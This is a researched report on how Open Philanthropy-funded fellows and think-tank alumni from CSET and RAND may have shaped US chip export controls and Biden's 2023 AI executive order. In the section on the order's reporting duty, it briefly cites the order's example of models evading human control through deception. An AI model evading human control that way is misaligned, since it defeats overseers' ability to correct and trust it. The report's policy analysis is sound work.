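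Zwetsloot always intended Open Philanthropy to be one funder among several. By late 2023, Horizon had also received money from the Maurice Amado Foundation and the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund. In its first year on its own, it spent $2.66 million. According to tax filings compiled by Grantable, it received $30.1 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave 39 percent of this. Another 58 percent came through donor-advised funds, so the share that came from Moskovitz and Tuna may be higher.

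### Politico's findings in October 2023

Horizon was little known until Bordelon (2023) reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico article, that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was working on AI legislation with Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each of whom had a Horizon fellow.

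| Host | Fellow's subject | The office's account |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Martin Heinrich (D-N.M.) | AI | The fellow always works under senior aides, and the senator decides policy |
| Sen. Mike Rounds (R-S.D.) | AI | No reply |
| Sen. Todd Young (R-Ind.) | Biosecurity | "Limited involvement in AI policymaking"; mainly helps with a national commission on biotechnology |
| Sen. Richard Blumenthal (D-Conn.) | AI | Would not say whether the fellow was working on the senator's plan to license AI developers |
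| House Science Committee | AI | Works under policy staff on the committee's priorities, which include innovation and competitiveness |
| Senate Commerce Committee | AI | Worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act; now a full-time employee |

Blumenthal's fellow had come to Congress straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows were also working at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, though Bordelon does not describe their work there.

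Six offices are a small part of Congress, and "took over" overstates what Bordelon found. But the six were well placed to influence AI policy in 2023. Schumer's group was leading the Senate's work on AI, Blumenthal had just published a licensing framework with the Republican Josh Hawley, and the two committees handle much of the legislation on science and technology.

The concentration of fellows around Schumer's group doesn't show that Horizon or Open Philanthropy put them there. Zwetsloot told Bordelon that Horizon doesn't direct fellows to particular offices, and under the programme's rules the fellow and the office choose each other. Senators who care about AI are more likely than others to want an AI specialist, and AI specialists presumably want to work for them. Heinrich, for example, had helped found the Senate AI Caucus in 2019, three years before Katz joined his office. One would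 expect the same concentration even if Open Philanthropy had never considered which offices fellows might join.

### The ethics objection

Tim Stretton directs congressional oversight work at the Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group. He told Bordelon that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, or draft legislation or educate lawmakers on topics where their funder could conceivably gain. He called the Horizon placements "a conflict of interest" and described them as the AI industry inserting its own staff into Congress.

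Stretton's objection concerns both the funder's opinions and its finances. Open Philanthropy had opinions about AI policy, so a Horizon fellow working on AI would fail the first part of his test, but so would many other fellows. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, has long sponsored a health policy fellowship in Congress and the executive branch. A strict version of Stretton's rule would keep its fellows away from health policy, which is the reason offices want them. If "specific" excludes only funders that favour a particular bill, and not those with a general interest in a subject, these fellows might pass, and so might the Horizon fellows. Stretton did not say where he would draw the line.

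The financial worry is about Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Muehlhauser, the fellowship's original programme officer, was on Anthropic's board by the time of Bordelon's article. Moskovitz pledged to put any returns back into philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy spokesperson Mike Levine said that Muehlhauser held no financial interest in the company. These ties are a fair reason to ask questions, but they don't make the fellows industry staff, since no AI company was paying them.

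David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to hide their connection to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism and the AI companies. He asked readers to imagine the American Israel Public Affairs Committee using an ostensibly separate foundation to fund foreign policy staff on Capitol Hill, and he called for full disclosure.

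Horizon had published its fellows' biographies and placements, and Bordelon drew on them. But someone who met a fellow in a Senate office would have had little reason to connect an unfamiliar nonprofit with a Facebook co-founder. Skaggs's remedy would be easy to adopt, since an office would only have to state who pays each fellow and who funds the payer. That disclosure would be useful whatever one thinks of effective altruism.

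### How well the answers hold up

Levine said Open Philanthropy and Horizon were separate, and that even when Zwetsloot's team were consultants, Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows." Zwetsloot said the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. He did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

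The fellowship's early documents cast doubt on the denials about screening. Levine may be right that the consultants handled the applications, but they used criteria that Open Philanthropy had published, including alignment with its longtermist priorities. Bordelon found milder criteria in a document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022. Open Philanthropy would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect any particular worldview. By October 2023, Horizon's page about the programme had no such language.

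Zwetsloot's answer may well be accurate for Horizon in 2023, but it leaves out how Open Philanthropy described the selection of the first cohort. Even then, the programme asked for shared interests, not shared beliefs, and someone can study catastrophic risks for years and conclude that they are small. The criterion may have kept affecting who applied after it was dropped. Horizon kept advertising on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers are much more likely than other technologists to worry about extinction, so it could attract many such applicants without screening for beliefs.

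Zwetsloot also pointed to Horizon's policy of turning down donors who appear to want the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes. This would stop a company from paying for a fellow to block a particular bill. It wouldn't affect a donor who wants more people with certain concerns to have careers in government, as Open Philanthropy did in 2021. That kind of donor can get roughly what it paid for even if fellows and their hosts are entirely free to choose their own work.

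### TechCongress and the fellows paid for by technology companies

Levine and Zwetsloot both defended the fellowship by pointing to TechCongress and the AAAS, which also pay for technology fellows in Congress. TechCongress has a bigger presence there than Horizon. Its *Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements* (2023) gives a goal of 24 technologists in Congress that year, more than the 15 congressional fellows the press had counted for Horizon in its entire history up to 2025. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists another 15 placed in 2026, whose subjects include AI, export controls and energy.

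TechCongress fellows also stay on as staff. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) lists one who became a policy adviser to Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, on AI, export controls and other matters, and another who joined the House Foreign Affairs Committee staff to work on technology export controls. Horizon fellows have taken very similar jobs. A staffer's work on export controls is therefore poor evidence of a link to effective altruism, because technologists who enter Congress by other routes do the same work.

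The closest comparison to the Horizon fellowship is a "rapid response" group of six AI fellows that the AAAS sent to the Senate. In December 2023, a few weeks after Bordelon's article, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund the group. Two of the six worked for Senators Heinrich and Rounds, whose offices also had Horizon fellows. Both offices apparently accepted expert help from whichever programme offered it, although the two programmes' funders wanted different things.

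The rules seem to treat these fellows alike. Bordelon cites the IPA as the legal basis for outside groups to pay the salaries of fellows in agencies and on Capitol Hill. Companies can't lend staff to an agency under that law, but they can give money to a nonprofit that does. The House and Senate also have their own ethics rules for people paid by outsiders. Stretton and Skaggs, who both know that system well, argued that the practice should change, but neither accused an office of breaking a rule.

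Stretton's test separates the company-funded fellows from the Horizon fellows. Microsoft, Google and Nvidia sell AI products or the chips that run them, so a rule on AI can cost them money directly. Open Philanthropy sells nothing, and any gain would come through Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic, which he has promised to give away. The company-funded fellows therefore have the clearer financial conflict of interest. The Horizon fellows may have the clearer conflict on policy, because Open Philanthropy set out to find people who shared its outlook, while five competing companies are unlikely to agree on everything they want from Congress.

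Both fellowships cost little compared with ordinary lobbying. According to Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 24 times what Open Philanthropy recommended in funding for that year's fellows. But a dollar spent on a fellow may buy more influence. A lobbyist has to ask for a meeting, while a fellow already works in the office and may be the only person there who can read a technical paper. Lazzaro's concern was this influence from inside government.

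### Did any fellow change a bill, a hearing or a memo?

Bordelon wrote that Horizon fellows on Capitol Hill "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills". His evidence was some photographs and an Open Philanthropy web page that lists "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues" among a congressional fellow's activities. But Open Philanthropy wrote that description in 2021, before it had placed anyone, and the description would fit almost any legislative aide. The photographs show at least two fellows, from the offices of Heinrich and Rounds, inside the closed AI Insight Forum in September 2023, where senators met technology executives and researchers. They prove that the fellows had some access, but not that the fellows affected what anyone said there.

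The offices' replies are the best evidence of what fellows worked on, but the offices have an interest in the answer. No senator wants to admit that a donor's employee wrote a bill, so an office would say that a fellow "works under the supervision of senior aides" whether or not it was true. The statement is still informative about how a congressional office works. Aides draft bills and members decide whether to put their names to them, so a fellow could greatly affect a bill's wording without affecting whether the bill exists.

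The Commerce Committee gave the most concrete answer. An aide said its fellow worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, which became law in August 2022 and includes provisions on AI research. The aide didn't say whether the fellow helped write the law or oversee it afterwards, but either way the work concerned government support for science and chipmaking, not the risk of human extinction.

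Two years later the argument had moved to export controls on advanced chips. The Washington Examiner's 2025 article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones. It also lists the Departments of Defense and Commerce, the White House, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, among the hosts of Horizon fellows.

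Horizon's profiles of two fellows mentioned export controls. One had done work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other, a data scientist, worked at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers the controls, and studied how they might reduce combined AI and biological risks. Both received offers to stay in government. The Examiner argued that Horizon's influence can therefore outlast the fellowship. This is true of the fellows' ideas and contacts, but once an office hires a fellow, the government pays the salary and the donor no longer has a say over whether the job continues.

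The profiles show that Horizon fellows worked on export controls and that Horizon publicized this work. They don't show what either fellow recommended or whether anyone followed the advice. The phrase "supporting export controls" could mean arguing for stricter controls or doing staff work for a committee that already oversees them.

The Examiner's strongest case concerns Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. While his Senate office hosted a Horizon fellow, it wrote letters with the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, raising concerns about Nvidia's relationship with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Senators later added it to their version of the annual defence bill. Banks's office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the GAIN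 AI Act.

The order of events fits the view that the fellow influenced Banks, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Banks wanted to be tough on China and hired help. The Examiner notes that national security hawks favour export controls for reasons unrelated to effective altruism. Choosing between the explanations would require something like a draft with the fellow's edits, a colleague's account, or a change in Banks's position that began when the fellow arrived, and none of these is public. Warren's involvement makes the simpler explanation a little more likely, since she signed on to the same concerns and the Examiner reports no Horizon fellow in her office.

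There is also some evidence that the fellows do not all share the same views. A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that they held a wide range of views on export controls and on effective altruism, and that some were sceptical of both. Horizon itself told the Examiner that its fellows "span the ideological spectrum" and that their hosts determine their work. A source close to Horizon has an obvious reason to say this, but some fellows have also published essays that criticise apocalyptic arguments about AI and oppose burdensome regulation. Those essays are easy to check, and they count against the view that the programme selects for a single doctrine.

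Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that one fellow had made a difference in the fellowship's first year by helping to run the government's programme of free Covid tests and masks. The fellow worked in a new office at the Department of Health and Human Services that, he said, might otherwise have struggled to find staff. He expected most of the other benefits to be "more nebulous and long-term".

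## How did think-tank researchers reach the White House, and did they shape chip controls?

Horizon's fellows mostly worked as junior staff, but a few researchers from CSET took much more senior government jobs. From 2021 to 2025, they helped run the Biden administration's policy on selling advanced chips to China. If EA-linked money affected any major federal policy before the 2023 executive order, the most likely one is chip controls.

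### The people who started CSET

Georgetown University announced the new centre on 28 February 2019 (Muehlhauser 2019, *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*). Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, describes eight members of the founding team, including the director, Jason Matheny. Going by those biographies, only two had a link to effective altruism apart from the grant itself.

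One was Matheny, whose outlook Open Philanthropy thought close to its own. He had worked in global health and co-founded New Harvest, a nonprofit that supports research on growing meat from cells. In 2007, before the movement had a name, he argued in "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction", published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, that extinction is worth preventing even if it is very unlikely, because preventing it would protect all future lives. The other was Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy.

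The rest of the team had conventional backgrounds for security policy. William Hannas had been the CIA's main open-source analyst of Chinese science. James Baker had been chief judge of the military appeals court, and Michael Sulmeyer had planned cyber policy at the Pentagon. Ben Buchanan taught at Georgetown and had written a book on cybersecurity and international relations.

Open Philanthropy wanted advice that security officials would take seriously, and it expected CSET's people to move into government. Its grant page listed preparing staff, students and others for "key roles within the policy community" among the goals. By its third round of funding, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. Former staff were working at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and in Congress, and some current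 staff were on fellowships in the executive branch and Congress.

### Jason Matheny

Matheny was well known in Washington before Open Philanthropy funded him. He had run IARPA and, according to The Cipher Brief's *Jason Matheny*, worked at Oxford, Princeton and the World Bank. He also served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018.

Jason Matheny worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, where he held three posts at once. He was deputy director for national security at OSTP, coordinator for technology and national security at the NSC, and a deputy assistant to the president. He became president of RAND in July 2022.

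Matheny is linked to effective altruism by funding, through CSET and later RAND, and by shared ideas, through his paper on extinction. The phrase "luminary in the effective altruist community," which the Washington Examiner quoted in 2025, is another person's description of him.

Critics also point to Matheny's tie to Anthropic. In a letter to him published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote that Matheny was one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and sat on Horizon's board. Anthropic says he had already left the trust, in December 2023, to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. It had named him a trustee in September 2023, more than a year after he left the White House, so the position can't explain what he did there. But he was still a trustee in October 2023, when he told RAND staff that their analyses had "informed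 new export controls."

### Ben Buchanan and the April 2026 documents

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) gave new details about how Buchanan entered government, based on records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) to bring in Buchanan, who was then directing CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, and asked him to help craft the administration's AI policies. Buchanan later became the White House's special adviser on AI.

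While Buchanan worked at the White House, Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. The usual complaint about such loans is that a donor pays the official. Horizon does pay its fellows, but taxpayers covered Buchanan's pay. Open Philanthropy had funded the centre where he worked before.

The Examiner's case connects Anthropic to the chip controls through a shared funder, Dustin Moskovitz. He funded CSET and was a major investor in Anthropic's first fundraising round, which raised $124 million in 2021. CSET's founding director hired a CSET colleague into the White House, where the colleague helped restrict chip sales to China. In 2025, Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the controls. Cruz had made a broader complaint in 2024, writing to federal agencies that AI staff on IPA loans might be shaping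 policy to benefit their organisations' funders.

Buchanan replied that he had always followed the law and ethics rules, and that his only bosses were Biden and senior White House staff. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the IPA to hire AI experts, and that Congress had passed it to bring academics like him into government.

His answer is convincing on legality, and the chain is weak evidence of corruption. Anthropic had no product on the market when Buchanan joined the White House, and it sent its letter more than two years after the first chip rule. Nothing in the Examiner's account suggests that Anthropic or Open Philanthropy asked either man for anything. The Examiner concedes that the ties don't prove the think tank or its donors dictated policy, since donors often back people who already agree with them.

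The documents show that Open Philanthropy backed Matheny, who then chose someone from the team he had built. Officials of all political views hire people they know, but this means a donor who picks the right director can end up with several acquaintances in government without requesting any of the appointments.

### Two other alumni

Tarun Chhabra probably mattered more to chip policy than either Matheny or Buchanan. He had been a senior fellow at CSET, and before that he had served on the NSC staff and written speeches for the secretary of defense, according to CSET's *Tarun Chhabra*. He also co-directed a Brookings initiative on China's global influence. In 2021 he became the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, and he later took Matheny's former title of coordinator. A speaker biography, the Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*, credits him with leading the development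 of US export control policy between 2021 and 2025. He is now Anthropic's head of national security policy.

Chhabra's documented link to effective altruism in those years is the money that supported CSET. His interest in competition with China was well established when he joined, and he had spent most of his earlier career in government.

Saif Khan wrote much of CSET's early work on semiconductors. He later worked at both of the institutions that made chip-control policy, first as a director for technology at the NSC and then as an adviser to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo.

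### What the October 2022 rule controls

Companies train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips, and American firms, above all Nvidia, design the best of them. Most of these chips come from factories in Taiwan that depend on American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can therefore restrict their sale even when they never pass through the United States.

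BIS first restricted chip sales through letters to Nvidia and AMD. At the end of August 2022, Nvidia disclosed that the government had restricted sales of its top AI chips to China, and AMD said the order covered its MI250 but not its older MI100 (Fortune, 2022). On 7 October, BIS published a general rule that required a licence for any chip that met two conditions. Officials would normally refuse the licence if the buyer was in China.

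The first condition was speed. BIS multiplied the number of operations a chip can perform, in trillions per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, and set the limit at 4,800. Nvidia's A100 performs about 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which puts it just over the limit at 4,992 (624 × 8). The second condition was that the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Chips training a large model split the work and must keep sharing results, so slow connections make a big cluster less useful.

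The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by slowing the connection. It sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with a transfer rate below the limit, as Fortune (2023) explained. BIS dropped the connection test in October 2023, which brought both chips under the controls.

The 2022 rule also covered supercomputers and chip factories. Exporters needed a licence to supply Chinese factories able to make advanced processors or memory, and Americans needed one to help those factories.

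### How it compares with CSET's advice

The main CSET proposal came from Khan and Carrick Flynn, who had previously worked on AI governance at Oxford. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020), they argued that China could not build a leading chip industry without equipment from a few democracies, chiefly the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. If those countries withheld the equipment, China would have to keep importing its best chips, and the democracies could refuse to sell to particular buyers. Chhabra, the official who later led chip policy, very likely knew the paper because he co-directed the Brookings series on China in which it appeared.

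| Part of the October 2022 rule | Earlier CSET advice | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for advanced AI chips going to anyone in China | Keep selling chips, with controls on particular users and uses | The rule is much broader |
| Licence for items going to very powerful Chinese supercomputers | Controls on particular uses | Similar, but Washington had been blacklisting Chinese supercomputing centres since 2015 |
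| Licence for equipment going to advanced chip factories | Withhold the equipment | Close |
| Licence for Americans who help those factories | Not a main proposal | Little |
| United States acts first and alone | Act with the Netherlands, Japan and other allies | Different; the Dutch and Japanese agreed to join in 2023 |

The rule closely matches what Khan and Flynn proposed on equipment but not on the chips themselves, the part of the rule most relevant to AI. They wanted China to stay dependent on imported chips, whereas the rule cut it off from the best ones.

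CSET's later research supported the chip ban better than its 2020 recommendations had. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) identified 273 companies that supplied AI equipment to the Chinese military and found that only 8 percent were on American export control or sanctions lists. *Silicon Twist*, published four months before the rule, identified 97 AI chips in Chinese military purchasing records, nearly all of them American-designed. If the military could buy through companies that were not blacklisted, blacklists would not work, and the obvious alternative was to ban sales to the whole country.

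The rule also fits awkwardly with the reasons Open Philanthropy gave for founding CSET. The 2019 grant page does not mention export controls, and it treats the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority as a danger. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Chhabra described a similar aim to ChinaTalk in *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, where he asked how long the United States could hold its advantage in chipmaking while China still couldn't make the technology itself. Someone worried about AI catastrophe can still support the controls, for example because a larger American lead would leave more time for caution, but that argument isn't evidence that effective altruists caused the policy.

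### The January 2025 rule and RAND

The Biden administration issued a second major rule a week before it left office. Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024), which previewed the plan, reported that the best chips Chinese firms could make were about five years behind the leading ones. By then officials worried about China getting American chips through third countries, and about where the world's largest AI data centres would be.

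The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world and sorted countries into three groups. Companies in 18 close allies would have faced few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes would have stayed shut out. Most of the world fell in between, with national ceilings equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027 and larger allowances for data centre operators that met security standards. BIS also proposed to control the weights of the most advanced closed models, the numbers a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run a copy.

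The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought parts of the rule were less dramatic than they looked, because most of the world's AI computing power was already in the United States. It expected the rule to mainly affect companies planning very large clusters in the middle group of countries.

Two RAND reports from the year before are relevant to the rule. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, listed 38 ways an attacker might steal a model and defined five levels of security against them. The rule reflected the same worry, but BIS used export licences, while the report mostly advised AI companies on protecting their systems. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024) examined chips with built-in limits, such as a chip that stops working unless its owner renews a licence. BIS did not require such limits. Neither report proposed national ceilings, the most contested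 part of the rule.

Matheny's remark about export controls doesn't supply the missing evidence. He made it in late October 2023, about a week after BIS closed the A800 loophole, so he was most likely talking about that change. He was also speaking to his own staff, and as head of the organisation he had good reason to tell them that their work mattered. The January 2025 rule is more firmly connected to CSET alumni than to RAND's publications, since Chhabra and Buchanan were both still in the White House when BIS issued it.

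### Who else wanted the controls

Other people wanted to restrict China's access to chips before CSET published on the subject. The first Trump administration cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American suppliers in 2018 and blacklisted Huawei in 2019. That year it also pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling China its most advanced chipmaking machines, which is essentially what Khan and Flynn recommended in 2020. In December 2020 it blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Pirate Wires similarly credits Trump's first term with starting AI policy and the conversation that led to the CHIPS Act.

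In its final report of March 2021, the National Security Commission on AI recommended keeping China at least two generations behind in chipmaking and working with the Netherlands and Japan to refuse most exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. The idea had support well outside effective altruism, since Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. But the commission was not a wholly independent source, because Matheny was a member and it cited CSET's research.

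CSET's other donors, such as the Hewlett Foundation, gave too little for their money to explain the policy. But defence think tanks with very different donors were also arguing for a harder line on Chinese technology.

The Biden administration's overall approach to China explains more about the chip controls than CSET's influence does. *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (Chivvis and Hsia, 2026) describes a framework for strategic competition that also aimed at coexistence, and it discusses export controls alongside the CHIPS Act, military relations and diplomacy with Beijing. In this account, the chip rules are one part of a strategy that the president and his senior advisers would have pursued with or without CSET.

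Republican hawks still back the controls on military grounds. When Trump loosened them, Matt Pottinger, his first-term deputy national security adviser, warned Congress that sales of Nvidia's H200 would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization" (Esposito and Sergi, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, 2026). Cruz's 2024 letter to Matheny mainly attacked RAND's disinformation research and its role in the 2023 executive order, rather than its work on chips.

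Washington would therefore very likely have tightened controls on Chinese chipmaking without Open Philanthropy's money, though it is less clear that the controls would have taken the same form. Officials writing the rule needed to know which machines China couldn't replace, how to define an AI chip and whether blacklists were working. CSET had spent three years studying these questions when few others in Washington had, and its former staff then held jobs where they could use that knowledge. The news site Semafor called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the chip restrictions, according to the Washington Examiner, and Chhabra had an even more senior role. CSET seems to have influenced the design, and perhaps the timing, of the controls more than the decision to impose them. The public record doesn't show who proposed the nationwide chip ban, so this is an inference from people's jobs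 and publications.

### What happened to the rules in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration abandoned the January 2025 rule. The 2022 controls, as Biden's officials later amended them, remained the basis of American policy, though Trump allowed large exceptions. The Examiner confused the two when it wrote that the administration "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports."

BIS announced in May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would replace it. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, only on 19 November 2026.

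The older controls changed less predictably. Nvidia had designed another chip for China, the H20, to stay within the 2023 limits. Fortune (2025) reported analysts' estimates that Nvidia shipped $12 billion worth of H20s there in 2024. The Trump administration halted those sales in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200. A BIS rule the next month replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Sellers had to have the chips tested in the United States, keep shipments to China below half of their American sales, and give the Treasury 25 percent.

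By May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to a House committee report described in the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). But in July a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Sales then picked up, and Nvidia booked $2.4 billion from H200s in China in the three months to October, about 2.2 percent of its data centre revenue, before stopping shipments (Business Today, *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*).

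In November the administration went back to tightening chip controls. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres outside China, which the earlier rules did not clearly forbid. The new rule requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that rents significant computing power to Chinese companies, and for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS (2026) said the Treasury and the NSC had written and directed it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December, calls it the biggest technology control of Trump's second term. Rhodium estimates that if Washington enforced limits on renting and smuggling and also withdrew the H200 licences, American computing capacity in 2027 would be 12 times, rather than six times, what Chinese firms could use.

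Trump's officials limited chip rentals to 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power, or roughly 760 H100s. In this respect they were stricter than Biden's officials, whose Diffusion Rule would have let companies ship more than twice that amount without a licence as a small order, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Trump's officials adopted their limit about two months after one of his political advisers circulated the White House memo against effective altruism.

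## What part did RAND play in the 2023 executive order and the institute that followed?

The evidence of influence is stronger for President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI than for chip controls, where the case for CSET's influence rests mostly on who held which job. RAND, the research organisation that Jason Matheny has run since leaving the White House, acknowledges that it recommended some of the order's provisions, and Politico reported that RAND staff supplied drafts. People still disagree about how much of the order came from RAND and whether RAND did anything wrong.

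### The gifts and the former officials

Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for work on AI in April 2023 and another $10 million for biosecurity in May, according to Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), a commentary on Politico's reporting about the Horizon fellows. Open Philanthropy's grant page lists a further $10.5 million in October, the month Biden signed the order.

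The reported totals differ because they count different gifts. The press figure of "more than $15 million" fits the April and May gifts ($15.5 million), while Senator Ted Cruz's figure of $16 million fits the April and October gifts, the two for AI. If the three gifts are separate, as their dates and purposes suggest, RAND received $26 million that year. The October gift probably paid for little or none of the work on the order, since Matheny was telling his staff about RAND's part in it before the end of October.

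The RAND official at the centre of the episode is Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist. He had managed research programmes at IARPA, Matheny's old agency, then worked on technology policy at the White House science office and the National Security Council. He and Matheny overlapped at both offices before moving to RAND in 2022, according to Politico's account as summarised in VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*. Politico called the two men "well-known effective altruists", which is the reporter's description, not their own. Alstott's documented link to effective altruism in 2023 is that Open Philanthropy helped to fund RAND's report on protecting AI models from theft, which he co-wrote.

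### Alstott's testimony

On 19 September 2023, six weeks before the order, Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats. In his written statement, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), he argued that existing AI models could already help terrorists plan biological attacks. He expected that as models improved and gene synthesis machines became cheaper, a lone attacker would eventually be able to cause a pandemic that killed millions.

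Alstott wanted the government to be able to see every stage of a dangerous model's development. A developer gathers thousands of advanced chips in one place, trains the model on them at a cost of millions of dollars or more, and then releases it. If the developer publishes the whole model online, anyone can copy it and the release can't be undone. Three of his six recommendations covered chips, security during training and safety checks before release. A fourth would have let companies share safety problems without fear of the consequences, and the last two concerned companies that make synthetic DNA.

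Alstott was more cautious when Maggie Hassan, the New Hampshire Democrat who chaired the hearing, asked about biological weapons. He said there was a risk but researchers were still working out its size, according to the transcript, the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023). RAND was comparing how quickly teams with and without AI could design a weapon, and had no results to share. Alstott was firmer about the remedy, saying officials could check selected models and "give a green light or a red light" to their release.

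Dewey Murdick, the director of CSET, testified beside him and disagreed about the danger from chatbots. Murdick thought the information needed to make a pathogen was already so easy to find that other measures, such as screening DNA orders, probably deserved higher priority. The two research centres had the same main funder for their AI work and both favoured screening, but they gave senators different accounts of the danger.

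Mitt Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that what he had heard frightened him and that he understood about half of the recommendations. He didn't expect the Senate or the House to write a bill on the subject.

### The reporting duty

The order Biden signed on 30 October goes well beyond catastrophic risk, with sections on civil rights, workers and other subjects. RAND's reported role mainly concerns Section 4, on safety and security. The most contested part of that section requires companies to report to the Commerce Department.

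The duty applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models". The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines these as broadly trained models, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Evading human control is the example most closely associated with effective altruists.

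Nobody can tell how dangerous a model will be before training it. Until the Commerce Department worked out something better, Biden's officials used computing power as a stand-in. Training consists of a vast number of simple arithmetic operations, which a company can estimate in advance from its chips and its schedule. The interim rules set three thresholds:

| What | Threshold |
|---|---|
| A model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
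| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations |
| A computing cluster in one data centre, with fast connections | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second |

Suppose a company trained a general model on 10,000 chips, each completing 10^15 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 in a common training format. Together the chips would complete 10^19 operations per second. A 100-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds, so it would take 8.64 × 10^25 operations, and the company would not have had to report it. A 120-day run would take about 1.04 × 10^26 operations, and the company would have had to report it before starting, because the requirement also covered planned training.

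The company's cluster would not itself trigger a report, because reaching 10^20 operations per second would take about 100,000 of these chips. A cluster that big could pass the limit for models in 11.6 days at its theoretical peak speed. Real runs take longer because chips seldom sustain that speed.

The example also shows how crude the measure is, since the 120-day model is unlikely to be much more dangerous than the 100-day one. But a count of operations is hard to dispute, while a company and the government could argue for months over whether a model "substantially" helps someone build a weapon. Alstott had told senators that 10^26 operations was several times more than any existing system had used, so at first the duty would have affected only the next generation of models.

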